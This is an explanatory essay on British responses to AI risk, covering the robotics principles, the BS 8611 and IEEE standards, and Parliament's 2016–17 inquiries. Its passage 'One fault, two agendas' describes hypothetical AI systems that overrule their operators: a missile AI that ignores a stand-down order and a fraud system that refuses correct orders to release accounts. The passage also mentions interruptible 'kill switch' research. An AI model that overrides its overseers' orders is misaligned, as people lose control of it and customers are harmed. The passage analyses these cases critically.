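Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge objected to the words themselves. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once, and proposed four separate scales:

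- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from existing AI or from something much more advanced?
- **Impacts:** are the effects immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

As an example of the confusion, they cited the American AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon and presented this as an answer to Nick Bostrom. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The two men's actual disagreement was about whether work on the danger was important and could achieve anything yet.

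The scales also show how badly two labels fit the British dispute. Here is one way to apply them:

| Worry | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing | Immediate, perhaps lasting | High | Moderate |
| A few firms holding everyone's data | Existing | Lasting | Medium | Large |
| Robot swarms starting a war by accident | Slightly beyond existing | Immediate | Low | Possibly extreme |
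| Machines superseding people | Far beyond existing | Permanent | Very low | Total |

Lawrence's data-oligarchy would usually count as a near-term worry because the technology already exists, but an oligarchy can last for centuries. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-term effects of existing systems, and they placed their own work in that area. Noel Sharkey's fear of accidental war is in some ways closer to Hawking's worry than to concerns about biased hiring software.

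However, money and time are limited even with better labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that there is some tension between working on the most extreme problems and the best-understood ones, and a funder with one grant left still has to choose. Huw Price also wanted people to care about both kinds of risk, and recommended a "joined-up approach" to avoid inefficient specialisation. This approach helps most where the same work is useful to both sides.

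A fair amount of work bears on both present harms and the far future. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found concerns about transparency, reproducible results and inadequate governance in both fields. *Bridging the gap*, a separate paper on AI policy, applies a legal idea to such overlaps, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons.

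### One fault, two agendas

The sceptic in The Conversation unintentionally supplied a good example by imagining an AI in charge of America's nuclear missiles during the Cold War. A reactor melts down and the power grid fails, and the AI concludes that the Soviet Union has attacked. The president tells it to stand down, but his voice is shaking. The AI takes this as a sign that somebody is forcing him to give the order, and launches the missiles.

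The article presents this as incompetence rather than malice, and as a reason not to fear evil machines. But a machine whose own reasoning leads it to ignore an order to stop is a clear case of Bostrom's control problem, which doesn't require malice.

A bank could run into the same fault tomorrow. Suppose its fraud-detection system freezes a customer's account by mistake, and an employee orders it to release the money. The system infers from the customer's nervous voice on the phone that a fraudster has fooled the employee, and it keeps the account frozen, so the customer can't pay the rent.

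Suppose the bank checks 1,000 correct orders to release an account and finds that the system refused 20 of them. A safety researcher would be alarmed that the system overrules its operators 2 per cent of the time. An ethics researcher would ask who the 20 customers were. If 200 of the 1,000 customers spoke English as a second language, and 15 of the refusals were theirs, the system refused 7.5 per cent of the orders for that group and about 0.6 per cent of the rest, a twelvefold difference. Both researchers would need the same records, and a release button that the system could not override would help with both problems.

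They would not need equally good solutions. If the bank discovers its mistake a week later, it can apologise and pay compensation. It may even want to keep some resistance to orders, because fraudsters do fool staff. Nobody can undo a missile launch. People who fear a superintelligent machine need a stop button that works the first time, even if the machine has predicted that somebody would press it.

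## What principles and standards did the roboticists write?

In 2010, British roboticists drafted a set of ethical principles that mentioned off-switches as a way to respect people's privacy, not to stop a dangerous machine. Alan Winfield, Joanna Bryson and Margaret Boden were among the drafters. Winfield later helped write a British standard for assessing the ethical risks of robots, and then led work on an international standard for finding out why a machine did what it did. Stephen Hawking's warnings came partway through this work, so the dispute over them did not start it.

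### Did Hawking's warnings prompt the work?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), hold a retreat where experts draft five principles |
| 2011 | EPSRC puts the principles online. The British Standards Institution (BSI) invites Winfield to join a working group on robot ethics |
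| May 2014 | Hawking and his co-authors publish their article |
| October 2014 | BSI publishes a draft guide for comment |
| December 2014 | Hawking speaks to the BBC |
| April 2016 | BSI publishes the guide as BS 8611. The engineers' association IEEE launches its own ethics initiative |
| 2022 | IEEE's transparency standard appears |
| March 2023 | BSI revises BS 8611 |

Hawking cannot have prompted work that began four years before his BBC interview. The BSI draft also came out before the interview. Winfield announced it at the Battle of Ideas, a debating festival in London, in a speech that Robohub published as *Robotics needs to get political* (2015). The draft listed 15 ethical hazards, which a committee could hardly have agreed on from scratch in the five months after Hawking's article. This committee had been working for about three years.

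*Robot ethics to ethical robots*, an account of Winfield's influence by his employer, the University of the West of England, says the principles grew out of two publicly funded projects on robots and society. EPSRC asked him to present the findings and then to help organise the retreat. The university also says the principles prompted BSI to form its group.

The drafters were reacting to public alarm that predated Hawking's warnings. Besides the five principles, they wrote seven messages for other roboticists, which *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) later reprinted. They thought that "fear-mongering has already happened", and they did not want to end up like the scientists working on genetically modified crops, whose statements in the press, they believed, no longer had any effect. In the last message they promised to contact journalists who got robots wrong. Winfield's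 2014 Observer article was in much the same spirit, so the principles may have influenced the British replies to talk of superintelligence more than the other way round.

The case for Hawking's influence is stronger after 2014. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) listed his warning, with those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among the events through which the world "woke up" to AI. Dan Palmer of BSI said in 2016 that robot ethics was "an area of big public debate right now", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *UK Standards Body Issues Official Guidance On Robot Ethics*. The list of hazards also grew from 15 in the 2014 draft to 20 in the published guide. That could reflect the wider debate, or the committee may have split some hazards in two.

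The number of sets of ethical principles for robots and AI also rose sharply, though not straight away. In the slides for a talk, *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI*, Winfield (2019) counted three sets from 1950 to the end of 2016 and 22 more by November 2019. If Hawking's interview had been the main cause, the surge should have begun in 2015. By 2017 people had other reasons to write principles, including biased algorithms, and fatal accidents with driverless cars soon gave them another.

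The roboticists had some influence on Hawking's allies. In January 2015 Hawking signed the open letter on AI research, which came with a set of research priorities. The version of those priorities that *AI Magazine* printed later that year cites the British principles.

### Five rules for people, not robots

The drafters wrote each principle twice, once in semi-legal language and once for the general public. In short:

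| Principle | The drafters' example |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | Farmers use guns on vermin, but using them on people outside warfare is wrong |
| 2. People, not robots, are responsible, and should keep robots within existing law, including privacy law | A care robot that records a patient day and night may help the hospital and still intrude on the patient |
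| 3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure | Toys and household appliances already have to be safe |
| 4. Robots are manufactured, and nobody should use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users | A company could claim that a robot toy has needs which cost the family money |
| 5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot | Britain registers the keepers of cars but not of cats |

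The roboticists began with the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov had invented for his fictional robots, which must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. They thought these laws useless in practice because a robot can't know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people often misunderstand orders. But their main objection was that a robot is a tool, so the rules should apply to whoever designs, sells or uses it, not to the robot.

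Suppose a robot drops a patient while lifting her out of bed. The robot has done wrong under Asimov's first law, but that doesn't help the patient, whereas the British principles let her look for a person to hold responsible. The designer may have chosen a weak motor, or the hospital may have ignored the weight limit, and the drafters accepted that they could share the blame.

She would first have to find them. The drafters suggested a public register like the one for cars, or an online licence for each robot naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Winfield has also talked of "robot licence plates", according to Richards, who reported on one of his lectures for the computing society BCS. Something similar might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had broken in. But the drafters were thinking of machines that roam the streets or work in schools and hospitals, and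 a physical plate can't be attached to a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

The exception to the first principle is the most obvious weakness in the set. Governments are the main customers for robot weapons, and they can describe almost any weapon as necessary for national security. The rule would stop a private firm from arming its security robots, but it would not restrict the military programmes that Noel Sharkey had been warning about since 2008. The drafters' only argument for the exception was a comparison of robots with guns, which are legal in war. Winfield later went further than the principle he had helped to write. Richards reports that Winfield told his audience that only humans had the right to decide whether another human lives or dies, and that he had signed a petition against autonomous weapons.

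The drafters were much stricter about civilian robots. They considered a phrase that would have let owners build in self-defence, such as a taser against thieves and vandals, but deleted it. They said this went further than existing law, under which the only question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault.

### What critics said in 2016 and 2017

In April 2016 Tony Prescott chaired a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine the principles. Winfield, Bryson and Sharkey helped organise it. Contributors considered whether the principles were right about what robots are, whether they covered everything important, and whether developers and lawmakers could use them.

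The workshop agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". Prescott and Szollosy report that the workshop adopted nine of 14 proposed changes by majority vote, although they describe only seven majority votes. A year later the drafters published the principles unchanged in the journal *Connection Science*, which printed the criticisms in the same special issue.

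Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, complained that the drafters had mixed up what the law already requires with what they would like people to do. The second principle, for example, says designers should obey the law, which they already have to do, while the ban on self-defence was an ethical demand that went beyond the law. Both use the word "should", so a designer can't tell from the principles which of them are legally binding.

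Prescott's own, more fundamental objection in *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) was that the drafters were too sure they knew the limits of future robotics, although he had told people in January 2015 not to panic about dangerous AI. He agreed that most robots were little more than tools, but he expected new kinds of entities that would combine some properties of tools with psychological capacities.

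This is a good objection to calling robots tools, but a weaker one to the rule that people are responsible for them. A dog is not a tool either, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. This works because owners can train a dog, predict roughly what it will do and keep it on a lead. It would not work for a machine that nobody could predict or restrain. The drafters could still name a responsible person, but that person could only pay for the damage.

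Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that whether a robot is safe depends on how people define its task. If a hospital robot's task is to lift patients, it is safe as long as it never drops one. If the task is to help them recover, a robot that does all the lifting may be harmful, because the patients' muscles waste away. The third principle, that robots should be safe, does not specify how to define the task, and a manufacturer will prefer the narrower definition.

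Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, made the strongest criticism, writing that the drafters had failed to create enduring principles because they had not begun with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. But the principles had already lasted beyond the drafters' retreat, since BSI had built them into a standard in 2016.

### How BS 8611 works

Winfield wasn't sure the BSI draft would ever become a standard. While it was out for consultation, he said in Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* that the process takes years and has many stages. BSI published the finished guide in April 2016, and he believes it was the world's first standard on robot ethics.

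Safety engineers have long assessed physical hazards, such as a robot arm that might crush someone's hand. The drafters of BS 8611 extended the same method to other kinds of harm. Winfield (2020), in *RoboTED*, quotes its three central definitions:

- **Ethical harm** is anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being.
- An **ethical hazard** is a possible source of such harm.
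- An **ethical risk** is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

For a talking robot in a nursing home, for example, the hazard is that it seems to care about the residents. The harm might be that a lonely man stops seeing his friends because he prefers the robot. The risk depends on how many hours he spends with it and how strongly it encourages him.

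The 2014 draft grouped its 15 hazards under four headings: societal, use, legal and financial, and environmental. In the published version, "use" became "application" and "legal and financial" became "commercial and financial". The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, loss of privacy, addiction and unemployment.

A trade-press review, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), went through the guide clause by clause. A designer who follows it does roughly this:

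1. She lists the people, and also the animals, that the robot is likely to affect, and the ways in which it might harm them.
2. She estimates each risk, in words or in numbers.
3. She changes the design to remove the hazard. If that isn't practicable, she adds safeguards, and she gives users the information they need, bearing in mind that some of them can't read a manual or hear an alarm.
4. She checks that the measures work, for instance by trying them on users, testing the software or consulting experts and lawyers.

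She should continue until the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase British safety engineers use for the point where reducing them further would cost far more than it is worth.

The guide includes a four-page table of examples. In one, the hazard is that a robot trusts a person it shouldn't, so somebody malicious or incompetent can take control of it. The designer would give the robot a model of appropriate human control and make sure it can reach a safe state whatever else it is doing, then verify the software and ask experts to check it. This is closer to the control problem than most of the listed hazards, although the danger comes from the person giving the orders.

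Other entries are harder to act on. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) noted that the guide raises the danger of "over-dependence on robots" without giving designers a definite answer. Sharkey told the paper that people who work with a machine that is usually right become lazy, "and then it gives you something really stupid". Making the robot more accurate would hardly prevent this, because people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

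BSI's general principle is that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. This gives designers a useful target, since nobody can reduce a risk to zero. But it compares one robot with one person. Suppose a careless human nanny has a 1 in 100 chance of passing on a family's secrets in any year, and a robot nanny has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The robot is ten times safer for any one family. But if 100,000 families own the robot and the risk comes from somebody hacking the manufacturer's server, all their secrets may leak on the same night, which is far more than any human nanny could reveal.

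### An ethical risk assessment of a teddy bear

Winfield demonstrated the method in 2020 on a fictional robot called RoboTed, inspired by the bear in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. RoboTed has cameras for eyes and motors in its arms and legs. It is connected to the internet, where a chatbot generates its speech. It learns its owner's name and face, responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories and sings songs. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely, watching, listening and talking through the bear.

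Winfield's assessment covered psychological risks, risks to security and transparency, and environmental risks, and the full paper also covered physical safety. For each hazard, he described the risk, rated it high, medium or low, and suggested how to reduce it. The three lines below illustrate what such a table might look like. Only the idea of the bear's bedtime comes from Winfield.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Action |
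|---|---|---|---|
| The child won't stop playing with the bear | She sleeps badly and sees less of her friends | Medium | After an hour the bear announces that it needs to sleep |
| Parents can watch through the bear's eyes | The child has no privacy, and a hacker could watch too | High | Remove the function |
| The child thinks the bear loves her | She is distressed when it breaks, or does whatever it suggests | Medium | Explain to parents and child what the bear is, and keep its talk of feelings to a minimum |

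The first line shows how the definition of risk works. If the child used to play with the bear for four hours a day and now has to stop after one, she is exposed to the hazard for a quarter as long. Each hour is as absorbing as before, so the designer has reduced how often the harm can occur but not its severity.

The remedy also causes a small ethical problem, because the bear doesn't need sleep, and saying that it does encourages the child to believe it is alive, which is the third hazard in the table. The fourth British principle allows this, because the drafters objected only to illusions that exploit people and thought it could sometimes be useful for a robot to seem intelligent. Even with the guide, the designer has to decide whether the remedy's benefit outweighs this hazard.

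Winfield found the exercise useful because it suggested new functions, such as the bedtime, and changes to the design. It also showed where the designers needed to talk to users, and led him to reject some functions as too risky. Rejecting risky functions is probably the most valuable result. The assessment has to come early because a company that has already built the child-minding camera will be reluctant to give it up.

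He also warned that the process is subjective and won't expose every risk. It depends on a team that can imagine how things might go wrong, and a company's own staff may be reluctant to look hard for problems. A one-off assessment would also miss a weakness in RoboTed. The bear's conversation comes from a chatbot on somebody else's computer, and the chatbot's makers can replace it after a child has the toy, which would make the assessment out of date.

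### IEEE and the chapter on superintelligence

BS 8611 is about robots. According to the trade-press review, its foreword excludes "non-embodied autonomous systems", which are AI systems without a body, such as chatbots. In the same month that BSI published it, the IEEE Standards Association, which publishes the technical standard for WiFi, began a much broader project covering all autonomous and intelligent systems.

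More than 1,000 volunteers in 13 committees produced the discussion document *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its second edition appeared in 2017 with over 100 issues and recommendations. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Winfield called the document's stance bold and political because it put human well-being ahead of economic growth.

One of the committees dealt with the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and another with autonomous weapons. This is the clearest trace of the Hawking dispute in the roboticists' work on standards. *Ethically Aligned Design* has a chapter on each subject, so the engineers who helped to write it could address both Hawking's worry and Sharkey's.

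But some chapters had more effect than others. IEEE also told every committee to propose new standards, and by early 2019 it had set up 14 working groups to draft them. Their subjects included privacy, biased algorithms, children's data, employers' data, facial analysis and the trustworthiness of news sources. None of the 14 titles mentions general AI, superintelligence or weapons. The proposed standard closest to Hawking's concern was P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems.

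There was a practical reason for this, apart from what engineers thought of Hawking. A standard has to describe something that a company can do and a tester can check. A tester can count how often a hiring program rejects women, but in 2019 there was no superintelligent machine to test and no agreement on what a safe one would have to do. The superintelligence committee could recommend more research, but it had little to offer a working group writing a standard.

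### Transparency, level by level

Winfield chaired the group that wrote P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. (The P stands for a standard still in preparation.) The principle behind it is that people should always be able to find out why a machine made a particular decision. His group thought that different people need to know different things:

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| Users | Simple explanations of what the machine is doing and why |
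| Safety certifiers | Technical details of how it works, with verified test results |
| Accident investigators | A log of what happened before and during the accident, including the machine's decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The certifiers' and investigators' reports, and evidence of how the maker controls quality |
| The public | Clear accounts for non-experts, along the lines of a documentary |

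Each of these groups has a scale of levels, from the minimum to the most that anyone can achieve, and a tester can check which level a machine has reached. On the users' scale, for example, an old woman with a care robot might be able to ask it "why did you just do that?" and get an answer in plain language. At a higher level, she could ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine.

The second question is harder because the robot has to predict its own behaviour in a situation that hasn't arisen, instead of consulting a record of what has happened. Winfield's ethical robots did something similar when they simulated their next move before making it. The answer is also more useful to her, because she learns how the robot will respond to a fall before she has one.

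A machine can do well on one scale and badly on another. A driverless car with an excellent data recorder might give accident investigators everything they need but give its passengers no information. A single transparency score would hide that difference, so it makes sense for the standard to use separate scales.

The standard's weak point is that a machine's explanations may not be true. A modern chatbot will answer "why did you do that?" fluently, but it may just be producing a plausible reason, as it would for a character in a story. To check, a tester would have to compare the answer with what happened inside the chatbot, and Winfield told The Guardian in 2016 that this was impossible to know for deep learning systems. He acknowledged in his article that full transparency might be very challenging for neural networks and for machines that keep learning. AI companies have since built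 nearly all their leading systems from neural networks, so the standard is hardest to meet for the machines people most want explained.

With the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka, Winfield also proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. EPSRC gave the university £428,068 to develop it between 2019 and 2024. The researchers planned to stage mock accidents with care robots, toys and driverless cars, using volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. Investigators can't tell from a log why a neural network made a decision, but they can see what the machine detected and what it did next.

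### Who uses the standards?

No law requires anyone to follow BS 8611. Companies can't claim to comply with it either, because BSI wrote it as guidance rather than as a specification. In his article, Winfield suggested several reasons why companies might still adopt voluntary standards. A licensing authority can require them for dangerous machines, and a government can make them a condition of its contracts. Some customers may prefer ethical products. Professional bodies also expect their members to behave ethically, and those members can put pressure on their employers.

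Contracts are probably the most promising of these incentives. If the National Health Service refused to buy any care robot without an ethical risk assessment, every manufacturer that wanted to sell to it would have to write one. A toy company's reputation is a weaker incentive, since parents in a shop can't see whether anyone assessed the toy.

The most detailed evidence of use comes from the university's account, written for the national exercise in which British universities submit examples of the effects of their research and compete for funding. The university therefore had every reason to list whatever it could find. The account makes a good case that the principles led to BS 8611, and that Winfield's part in both led IEEE to invite him onto its project.

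There is much less evidence from industry. UNI Global Union, a federation of more than 650 trade unions, included the ethical black box in its own principles for AI and cited the British principles. The company Sastra Robotics referred to the IEEE initiative in a statement on ethics. Neither example shows that any manufacturer changed a robot. In early 2018 Winfield asked on Twitter who in robotics and AI was doing ethical governance well. He received quite a few nominations but had not yet looked into them all when he wrote about it.

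Some companies may assess ethical risks and keep the results to themselves. Nobody can claim compliance with BS 8611, so there is no list of users, and the lack of public examples is only modest evidence that few companies do these assessments. Winfield wanted companies to publish theirs for this reason. After the RoboTed assessment, he published another in 2023, on a hospital disinfection robot, but academics' use of their own method isn't evidence that manufacturers use it.

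### The 2023 revision and what the newer standards took

BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016), remained in force until 27 March 2023, when a new edition replaced it. BSI (2023) updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the part on checking that the measures work, to help users identify risks better. It says the guide covers a robot's whole life. In its notice of the revision, BSI explained that new types of robot had brought new ethical problems, and warned that the suggested remedies might not be enough in every case.

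In July 2024, nearly 16 months after BSI withdrew the old edition, the AI Standards Hub's British directory of AI standards still listed it as published in the entry *Robots and robotic devices* (2016).

The timing of the revision was unlucky, because BSI put the draft out for comment at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published the final version the same month Winfield signed the letter asking for a pause in AI training. By then he was worried about AI systems that had no bodies, but the revised guide is still about robots.

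The influence of BS 8611 on newer AI standards is easiest to trace through Winfield, who took the idea of a practical method for handling ethical risks from BSI to IEEE. P7000, the first standard in the IEEE series, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system, which is close to what BS 8611 does for robots. However, the two committees could easily have arrived at that idea separately, since both were adapting safety methods that engineers already used. The 2023 edition of BS 8611 is still a British standard, although the trade-press reviewer thought in 2017 that it might become an international one.

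### Machines that change themselves

One hazard in the 2016 guide is close to Hawking's fear. According to The Guardian, BSI warned of machines that "might develop new or amended action plans" with unforeseen consequences. A short section on robots that learn divides learning into three classes, depending on whether the robot learns about its surroundings, gets better at its task or changes its strategy. Two robots that leave the factory identical may learn different things and become dangerous in different ways, so BSI recommends that designers and operators be able to identify the changes in each one.

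This advice is sensible for a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned the layout of a house, but it is much harder to follow when a machine changes in ways its makers don't understand. Winfield told MPs in 2016 that engineers usually verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will never change, so what they have proved may no longer hold once it has learned something. If a care robot passes six months of safety tests and then learns for one night, it is, strictly speaking, no longer the robot they tested.

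Winfield thought engineers might avoid part of the problem by not using neural networks where safety was critical. The guide offers another possibility, a separate "ethical verification system" that monitors the main controller and checks what its actions would lead to, like the governor in Winfield's experiments. By 2018 he had come to doubt that robots such as driverless cars should have ethical rules at all, because a hacker who changed the rules could turn a whole fleet into weapons.

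BSI's method also relies on a designer to assess the machine before people use it, but in Hawking's scenario the machine takes over the designer's job. Claude's part in Anthropic's research is still a long way from that, since people remain responsible for the result, as the second British principle requires. But if a machine kept redesigning itself, a person would have to repeat the assessment after each redesign or let the machine do it. And if the machine could do things no human can, BSI's rule that a robot should be no riskier than a human operator wouldn't help, because there would be no human operator to compare it with.

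## What did Parliament and the research centres take from each side?

Alan Winfield told MPs in 2016 and peers in 2017 that companies could ignore his voluntary standards unless the law gave them force. Researchers who worried about superintelligence also gave evidence, but MPs and peers concentrated on AI already in use, as Winfield wanted. Ministers put the dangers of the most advanced systems at the centre of their policy only in 2023, after ChatGPT arrived. The research centre that Hawking opened in Cambridge in October 2016 came to include people from both sides.

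### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. According to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee did so because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government couldn't produce one. That reason had nothing to do with Hawking. The committee invited submissions on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

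The MPs had heard the warnings. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the hearing on 24 May with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Other members mentioned *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Demolition Man*. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said general AI was "an extremely long way away". Jim Dowd asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws. Philip Nelson of the research councils referred him to the five principles that Winfield and others had drafted in 2010, but said he was "reluctant to try to recite them now".

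None of the 12 witnesses had taken a leading part in the argument over Hawking, though Winfield and Tony Prescott sent written evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, spoke for people worried about the long term. He shared a panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons. Blackwood asked Moyes whether Hawking helped the debate by calling AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes replied that he had "no idea" how general intelligence would develop, and that his group dealt with weapons in the comparatively near future.

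Cotton-Barratt mildly defended Hawking, adding that the outcome could also be "somewhere in the middle". He told the MPs that in surveys the average AI expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He said it would be too early to study such distant dangers with most technologies, because research gets easier once people have something to examine. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. Murray Shanahan had taken much the same view in 2014.

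Cotton-Barratt advised the MPs to leave the long-term questions open for now and write rules for existing systems that would still work if those systems became far more capable. A hospital, for example, might require a doctor to check every diagnosis that a program makes. This works while the program makes 40 diagnoses a day and the doctor can follow its reasons, but no doctor could properly check a later version that made 40,000 a day for reasons no doctor understood.

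He also thought, though he said he wasn't sure, that letting machines decide to kill might be a "natural bright line", which governments should think carefully before crossing even if it looked beneficial in the short term. This gave MPs a long-term argument, from a colleague of Bostrom's, for the limit that Noel Sharkey wanted.

### What the MPs recommended

The MPs quoted Hawking and his co-authors in their introduction, including the line that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Hawking's warnings had little visible effect on the MPs' recommendations.

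| Concern | Who raised it | What the MPs recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions, bias and privacy | Winfield, Prescott, Microsoft and others | A standing Commission on AI to draw up principles and advise on regulation |
| Autonomous weapons | Moyes | Nothing specific |
| Human-level AI and beyond | Cotton-Barratt | Nothing specific |
| Jobs and skills | Rose Luckin of University College London, among others | A digital strategy and more flexible training |
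| Britain's robotics industry | Rob Buckingham of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, among others | A leadership council and a national strategy |

The MPs set out Moyes's view on weapons and the government's in three paragraphs and did not choose between them. Sharkey's main cause therefore made no more progress in this inquiry than Hawking's. When the MPs published the report in October, their interim chair, Tania Mathias, played down the more dramatic possibilities. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quotes her saying that AI "has some way to go" before it produces robots like those in *Star Wars*.

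But the report did include some work on the control problem, in a passage on checking that software works as intended. The MPs mentioned that Google DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. Bostrom's colleagues had been studying this problem of machines that resist being switched off, but the MPs treated it as ordinary software testing. Three of the MPs had also visited DeepMind that June, where Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman answered their questions, and the notes of the visit list safety and ethics among the topics.

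The proposal for a Commission came from several sources. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied groups had jointly suggested one modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Nesta, a foundation that supports innovation, wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Jennings praised the Warnock inquiry at the hearing, and Winfield suggested a working group or perhaps a Royal Commission, an idea he credited to the MP Tom Watson. The MPs discussed the joint submission and Nesta's proposal just before making their own, so both clearly had some influence. But so many people were asking for much the same thing that the MPs might well have recommended a Commission even if any one of them had not suggested it.

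The long-term researchers' influence is clearer in the committee's praise for British research. Cotton-Barratt, describing his own institute and its counterpart in Cambridge, had told the MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in studying the effects of AI and had "intellectual leadership". The committee used both phrases in its conclusions.

The MPs also quoted Winfield on the need to inspect a disastrous decision and on why people trust airliners. In his written evidence of May 2016, *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, he argued that ethics should inform standards and standards should underpin regulation. He cited European surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in 2014. In the later survey, the share was 82 per cent among those who had experience of robots and 60 per cent among those who hadn't. People who like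 robots are more likely to buy one, so these figures don't prove that experience improves people's view of robots.

Winfield also warned that most ethical work so far had dealt with robots, and that work on software already in use, such as search engines and translation systems, needed "greater urgency". He was right about that, but he did not get the regulation he hoped for. Buckingham and techUK, which represents technology companies, had warned against too much red tape, and the MPs decided it was too soon for rules covering the whole field.

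The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day the Royal Society (2017) published a comment from Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led its work on data governance with the British Academy. They welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. This fell well short of a Commission, and nine months later Winfield was still asking Parliament for a watchdog.

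### Hawking opens a research centre

On 19 October 2016, a week after the MPs published their report, Hawking spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre had £10 million and brought together Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Cotton-Barratt had already mentioned the centre to the MPs in May, so their report can't have prompted its creation.

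Hawking was much more hopeful than he had been on the BBC. In the text the University of Cambridge published, he joked that people spend a lot of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change to study the future of intelligence. He repeated his view from May 2014 that computers could in theory exceed human intelligence. He hoped AI would help undo some of the damage industry had done to nature and help end disease and poverty.

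He turned to the dangers only after that, starting with autonomous weapons, new ways "for the few to oppress the many", and disruption to the economy. He gave one sentence to the last danger, that AI might develop a will that conflicted with humanity's.

The first three were much the same dangers that Sharkey and Neil Lawrence had been warning about. Hawking and his co-authors had already discussed weapons and the economy in May 2014, before any of the main British replies, so the overlap does not show that his critics changed his mind. The BBC interview had made his views seem narrower than they were.

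Margaret Boden, who sat on the centre's advisory board, spoke at the same event. She called AI "hugely exciting" but said that its limitations "present grave dangers given uncritical use". Unlike Hawking, who feared a machine too capable to control, she feared that people would rely on machines that weren't capable enough. The centre's researchers could study both dangers. Its first seven projects included one on regulating autonomous weapons, which was Sharkey's subject, and another on trust and transparency, which was Winfield's.

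Huw Price was the centre's academic director, and Shanahan led Imperial's part. Winfield was an associate fellow by October 2017, the year he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy". His fellowship shows that the two camps were willing to share an institution, but not that either persuaded the other, since an associate fellow may have little to do with a centre's daily work.

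Hawking gave himself some credit for the centre. After recalling the 2014 article calling for research, he said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!" The university didn't say in its announcement that the article led to the grant. Price and his Cambridge colleagues were already an established, well-connected group and could have won the money without it, though Hawking's fame may have helped.

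### Washing machines in the House of Lords

The Lords set up their own committee on AI, under Lord Clement-Jones, and it questioned Winfield on 17 October 2017. Neither he nor the peers mention superintelligence in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017). Winfield told them that AI systems were "just engineered systems like washing machines and word processors". He answered "Exactly" when Clement-Jones remarked that this was almost like stripping away the mystique.

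Lord Levene responded to the comparison by describing how a washing machine had caught fire and virtually gutted a house he owned. He asked who was responsible in such cases. Winfield said it was typically the final manufacturer, as with aircraft, even if a supplier had made the faulty part. That rule is sensible for a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, but harder to apply to one that keeps learning in its owner's house, a problem Winfield had described to MPs the year before.

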